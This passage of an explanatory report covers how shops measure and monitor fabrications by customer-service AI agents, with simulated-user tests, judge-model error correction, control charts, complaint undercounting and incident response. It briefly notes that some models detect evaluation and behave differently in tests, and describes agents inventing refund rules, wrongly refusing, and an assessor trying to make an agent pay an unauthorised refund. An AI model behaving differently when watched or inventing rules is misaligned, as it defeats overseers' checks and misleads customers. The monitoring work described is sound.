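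Differences in the transcripts may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of messages from a simulator built on GPT-4o, and the simulator was polite three times as often as people were. A simulated customer might give her full name, email address, order number and purchase date in her first message, while a real one writes that she needs help with a return "under Sarah". The AI agent then has to ask for the rest, and it can make a mistake at each step.

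Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can either underestimate or overestimate how often an AI agent succeeds with real people. On shop tasks that their agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. A firm therefore can't correct its simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points. Replacing one simulator with another also changed the success rate by almost nine points.

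The same study found large differences in success rates between groups of customers. The AI agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. A firm that tests only with questions written by its own staff may miss these differences.

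Both studies measured completed tasks rather than fabrications, and their participants were acting out instructions, so real customers may differ from them. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), a simulated user can't decline the goal it was given, whereas a real customer may give up. This difference is particularly relevant to wrongful refusals.

The best test questions come from current customers. Before launch, a shop can have the AI agent draft replies to live questions while representatives check each draft and send their own answer. No customer sees the agent's fabrications, and the questions have a realistic mix of subjects, spelling and missing details. But this test ends at launch. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that controlled tests can't reproduce the variety of real use.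 They add that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in tests.

### Correcting for a judge model's mistakes

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so firms often use a judge model. Its raw count can be badly wrong when fabrications are rare. Suppose the judge catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers, and the true fabrication rate is 0.5%. Out of 10,000 answers, 50 are fabrications, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 199 of the 9,950 sound answers. That makes 244 flags, an apparent fabrication rate of 2.44%, which is nearly five times the true rate.

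If the shop knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (2.44% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 0.44% ÷ 88% = 0.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for judge models. The firm estimates the two error rates from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. It then reports a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both those estimates and the live sample.

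The calibration set doesn't need the same proportion of fabrications as live traffic, because the formula uses the two error rates separately. The shop can therefore add known fabrications, which helps because 1,000 random answers at a rate of 0.5% would contain only about five, too few to estimate the catch rate. It should take the added ones from real conversations where possible, because fabrications written for the test may be easier to spot.

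For a limit as low as 0.2%, though, a small error in the judge's assumed false-flag rate can badly distort the corrected rate. If the judge really flags 2.4% of sound answers and the shop believes it flags 2%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.95% instead of 0.5%. If the judge really flags 1.5%, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how large the uncertainty can be. It used the formula to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, the model identified 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly flagged three of the other 94. Three in 94 is about 3%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. That range may be narrow enough for measuring something common, but it is too wide for measuring a fabrication rate of 0.2%.

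A larger calibration set improves the estimate, but only slowly. To measure a true fabrication rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, the shop's staff would have to grade nearly 100,000 sound answers just to estimate the judge's false-flag rate precisely enough. They could get the same precision without the judge by grading a random sample of about 19,000 answers themselves.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate, which is then small. The paper considers an alternative that takes the fabrication rate people found in the calibration set, adds the judge's rate on live answers, and subtracts the judge's rate on calibration answers. This can give a narrower interval, but Lee and colleagues found that existing alternatives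 to their correction can be biased if the live and calibration answers differ.

A shop can avoid most of the problem by using the judge to sort answers for staff to check, rather than to count fabrications. In the example, staff would read all 244 flagged answers, find the 45 fabrications, and then read 1,500 of the answers that the judge passed. If those are all sound, the judge probably missed no more than about 20 fabrications. The batch of 10,000 would then probably contain between 45 and 65, so reading 1,744 answers is enough to show that the shop is well over a limit of 0.2%.

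### Control charts

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that firms should monitor deployed models with statistical process control, the methods factories use to detect when a machine has drifted. The firm tracks a number over time and raises an alert when it changes more than chance would explain. The number could be the fabrication rate, but Xie also suggests tracking how often the model refuses to answer or how often people correct it.

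The simplest version, a Shewhart chart, looks at each week separately. If the shop reviews 2,000 answers a week and its fabrication rate is exactly at the 0.2% limit, it should find four fabrications in an average week. An alarm set at ten fabrications would sound by chance in only 0.8% of weeks, or about once in two and a half years. But if the rate doubles to 0.4%, the expected number is eight and the alarm sounds in only 28% of weeks, so the shop would take three and a half weeks on average to notice the increase. Reviewing 4,000 answers a week and setting the alarm at 16 would keep false alarms equally rare and catch a doubled rate in 53% of weeks.

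The shop can make better use of the answers it already reviews. Three weeks with eight, seven and nine fabrications don't trigger an alarm set at ten a week, although together they are very unlikely at a rate of 0.2%. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart can detect such a run by combining the weekly counts. Each week the shop takes the number of fabrications, subtracts a reference value somewhat above the expected four, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. With a reference value of five and an alarm at eight, those three weeks bring the total to three, then five, then nine, which triggers the alarm.

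| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm at 0.2% | Average time to notice 0.3% | Average time to notice 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more in one week | 123 weeks | 12 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| Running total reaches eight | About 170 weeks | 8 weeks | 3.3 weeks |

The CUSUM chart detects both higher rates faster, even though it gives fewer false alarms, and its advantage is clearest for the smaller increase. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, reports a larger advantage for measurements that follow a bell curve, compared with a simple chart that gives a false alarm only once in 370 observations. For a shift of two standard deviations, which here is the rise from four fabrications to eight, the CUSUM chart cuts the average delay from 6.3 observations to 4.0. For half that shift, it cuts the delay from 43.9 to 10.4. The simple chart is slightly quicker for very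 large shifts, so firms often run both.

No method can eliminate the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that any given rate of false alarms has a minimum average delay, and that CUSUM approaches it as false alarms become very rare. The paper applies the method within a single answer to detect where the model starts making things up. For the fabrications it caught, a trained version reacted within 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 31 for a simpler detector. A shop could use something similar to stop a reply before sending it.

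A shop whose normal fabrication rate is far below its limit should base the chart on the normal rate. If it usually finds one fabrication a week, an alarm set to go off at five will do so by chance in 0.4% of weeks. If the rate rises to the limit of four a week, the alarm will go off in 37% of weeks, so the shop has a good chance of reacting before the rate goes far above the limit.

The chart also depends on the grader. If the supplier updates the judge model and its false-flag rate goes from 2% to 2.4%, the number of flags rises even though the answers haven't changed. Staff should therefore confirm the flags before anyone acts on the chart, but they don't need to grade every answer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human grades with many from a model. The method was tested on a small question-answering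 model whose questions suddenly became harder, and it raised the alarm sooner while keeping the false-alarm rate below the chosen limit of 15%.

Even a good weekly chart is too slow to catch a false rule that the AI gives to everyone who asks about refunds. The shop needs to search daily for replies that suddenly start repeating a rule or number that isn't in its policies.

### Why complaints undercount

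Complaints are free and come from real customers, but they are a poor substitute for a random sample because a customer complains only if she discovers that the answer was false, and she often can't. If the AI agent invents a shorter return period, she may throw away the receipt and never learn that she had another two weeks.

Customers are also poor judges of whether an AI agent has done its job, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of a correct answer. Of the interactions that failed τ-bench's automatic check in Zhou and colleagues' study, people rated 70.6% as successful. The check wrongly fails some interactions because it accepts only one final state of the database, so the figure doesn't show that customers miss 70% of errors.

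Complaints also come slowly. A customer who reads "Your refund has been sent" will probably wait several days before writing again. The interviews in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) cover an insurance system whose developers learn of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

A random sample lets the firm estimate how many false answers customers don't report. If the sample implies 200 false answers a month and 14 customers complain, there are about 14 false answers for every complaint. This ratio will be much higher for wrongful refusals than for broken promises, so the firm should calculate it separately for each type of error.

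Complaints are still useful as warnings. If even one customer quotes an invented rule, the firm has the exact wording to search for, and it should search without waiting for the chart to show a problem.

### After an alarm

**The firm should restrict the subject first**, before it knows the cause of the alarm or even whether the alarm is real. For the shop that gets 10,000 refund questions a month, or about 333 a day, sending them all to representatives costs an extra $5.50 each, or roughly $1,800 a day. If the alarm is real and every refund answer is false, at an average loss of $100, leaving the AI agent running costs customers about $33,000 a day. The shop should restrict the subject if it thinks the chance of such a fault is more than 5.5%. If the suspected fault affects only one refund answer in ten, that threshold rises to 55%, and it makes sense to investigate first. A shop without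 enough representatives can instead use an approved sentence that links to the returns policy.

**To correct the source**, staff should look at what the software retrieved for the false answers and at what changed before they began. The fault probably started soon after the running total last stood at zero. The total also gives a rough estimate of the new rate. In the example, it reached nine over three weeks, so the shop was finding about 5 + 9/3 = 8 fabrications a week, or 0.4%. If the cause is a missing exception or an old help page, the repair may take minutes. If the supplier has changed the model, the shop may have to return to the previous version while it tests the new one.

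When the AI agent has given a false answer, the shop should find everyone who received it, because correcting the agent, as Air Canada's employee promised to do, helps only later customers. The shop can run the judge model over every conversation on the subject since the fault began. Searching for the exact false sentence isn't enough, because the model words it differently each time. The judge's flags are much more reliable here than when it measures a low rate, because false answers are common. If 1,000 of 4,000 conversations contain the false rule, it flags 900 of those and 60 of the 3,000 sound ones, so 94% of its flags are right. It misses the other 100 false ones, so the shop should email the correct rule to all 4,000 customers, which costs almost nothing.

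The search works only if the firm still has the conversations. A shop that deletes them after 30 days can't find the people it misinformed two months ago. But keeping them reduces customers' privacy, and participants in NIST's workshops raised privacy as an obstacle to monitoring.

The shop should compensate customers harmed by the false answers. A customer who was wrongly refused a return should be able to make it now, even if the deadline has since passed. One who paid to post a machine back because the AI agent promised cash should at least get the postage back. The shop can calculate most of these sums from its order records without waiting for claims, but not the loss to someone who bought a different product because of a false answer, so the email should also tell customers how to ask for more. Firms have a legal reason to act promptly, since the CMA warns British businesses that authorities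 may force them to compensate consumers as well as fine them.

The firm should decide beforehand when to switch off the whole AI agent, because on the day somebody will always have a reason to leave it running. Good grounds for switching it off include:

- staff can't tell which subjects the fault affects;
- the rate on other subjects stays above the limit after the firm has restricted the first one;
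- the AI agent is making payments or changing orders wrongly, and the software isn't stopping it;
- one false answer could seriously injure somebody, and staff can't reliably block the subject.

Before turning a subject back on, the shop should test the questions that failed along with new ones on the same subject, because a repair can work for one wording of a question and fail for others. It also has to recalculate any confidence threshold it uses for escalation. The shop can make the chart more sensitive after the restart by starting the running total at four instead of zero. If the repair has failed and the rate is still 0.4%, the alarm will sound after an average of two weeks instead of 3.3.

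### What firms do in practice

Most of this goes well beyond what firms are known to do. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and, between July and October 2025, surveyed people who build AI agents. Of the 31 survey respondents with systems in use who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the output, 52% used judge models and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no standard set of test questions with known answers. They depended on customer feedback, monitoring live use, and comparing two versions with different users.

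The more careful teams used something close to the sorting method described above. All those that used a judge model also had people review answers. At least two sent low-confidence answers to experts and also randomly sampled the high-confidence ones, which is the only way to find out how often a confident answer is false.

These figures cover many kinds of work, and only 40% of the systems mainly served outside customers. The respondents came largely through the researchers' own events and professional networks, so they may be more diligent than average. The survey is also a year old. It doesn't show how many firms could state their fabrication rate, and no public study seems to show this.

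NIST's report suggests that lack of effort isn't the only cause of the gap. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring AI systems. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another observed that efforts to track incidents depend heavily on news coverage.

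### Standards that require regular tests

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires testing for fabrication. According to its text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, firms whose systems generate text or speech must appoint outside experts to evaluate false outputs at least every three months. The experts' report must list the risks they tested, their methods and findings, and a timetable for repairs. Firms must also have a plan for responding to hallucinations, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. BSI, the British standards body, audits firms' policies and operational controls for the certificate.

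Independent testing every quarter is more than most firms seem to do, but the requirement sets neither a sample size nor a pass mark. A firm could meet it by testing 100 questions and finding no errors, which shows only that its fabrication rate is probably below 3%, or by finding a rate of 5%, documenting it and scheduling repairs. A buyer who sees the certificate should ask for the number of questions, the subjects and the results. Quarterly tests can't replace monitoring. If a fault in refund answers begins the day after a test, a shop with 10,000 refund questions a month could give 30,000 false answers before the next test.

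The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which is behind the standard, has argued for testing after changes as well as at fixed intervals. Its *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists events that should prompt a targeted reassessment, including a new model version, edited instructions, different document sources, new powers to make payments, a new group of customers and a serious incident. The company also wants firms to test whether their staff can pause the system. The advice is sensible, although AIUC has a commercial interest in how much testing firms do.

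Records of such tests may also matter for insurance like Armilla's. A firm that has never measured its AI agent's normal error rate would find it hard to prove that the agent had got worse.

AIUC's submission also advises against universal numerical thresholds for deciding which uses of AI are important enough to need closer review. In one of its examples, an assessor tries to make an AI agent pay an unauthorised refund and reports the results against a stated criterion. The financial institution, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
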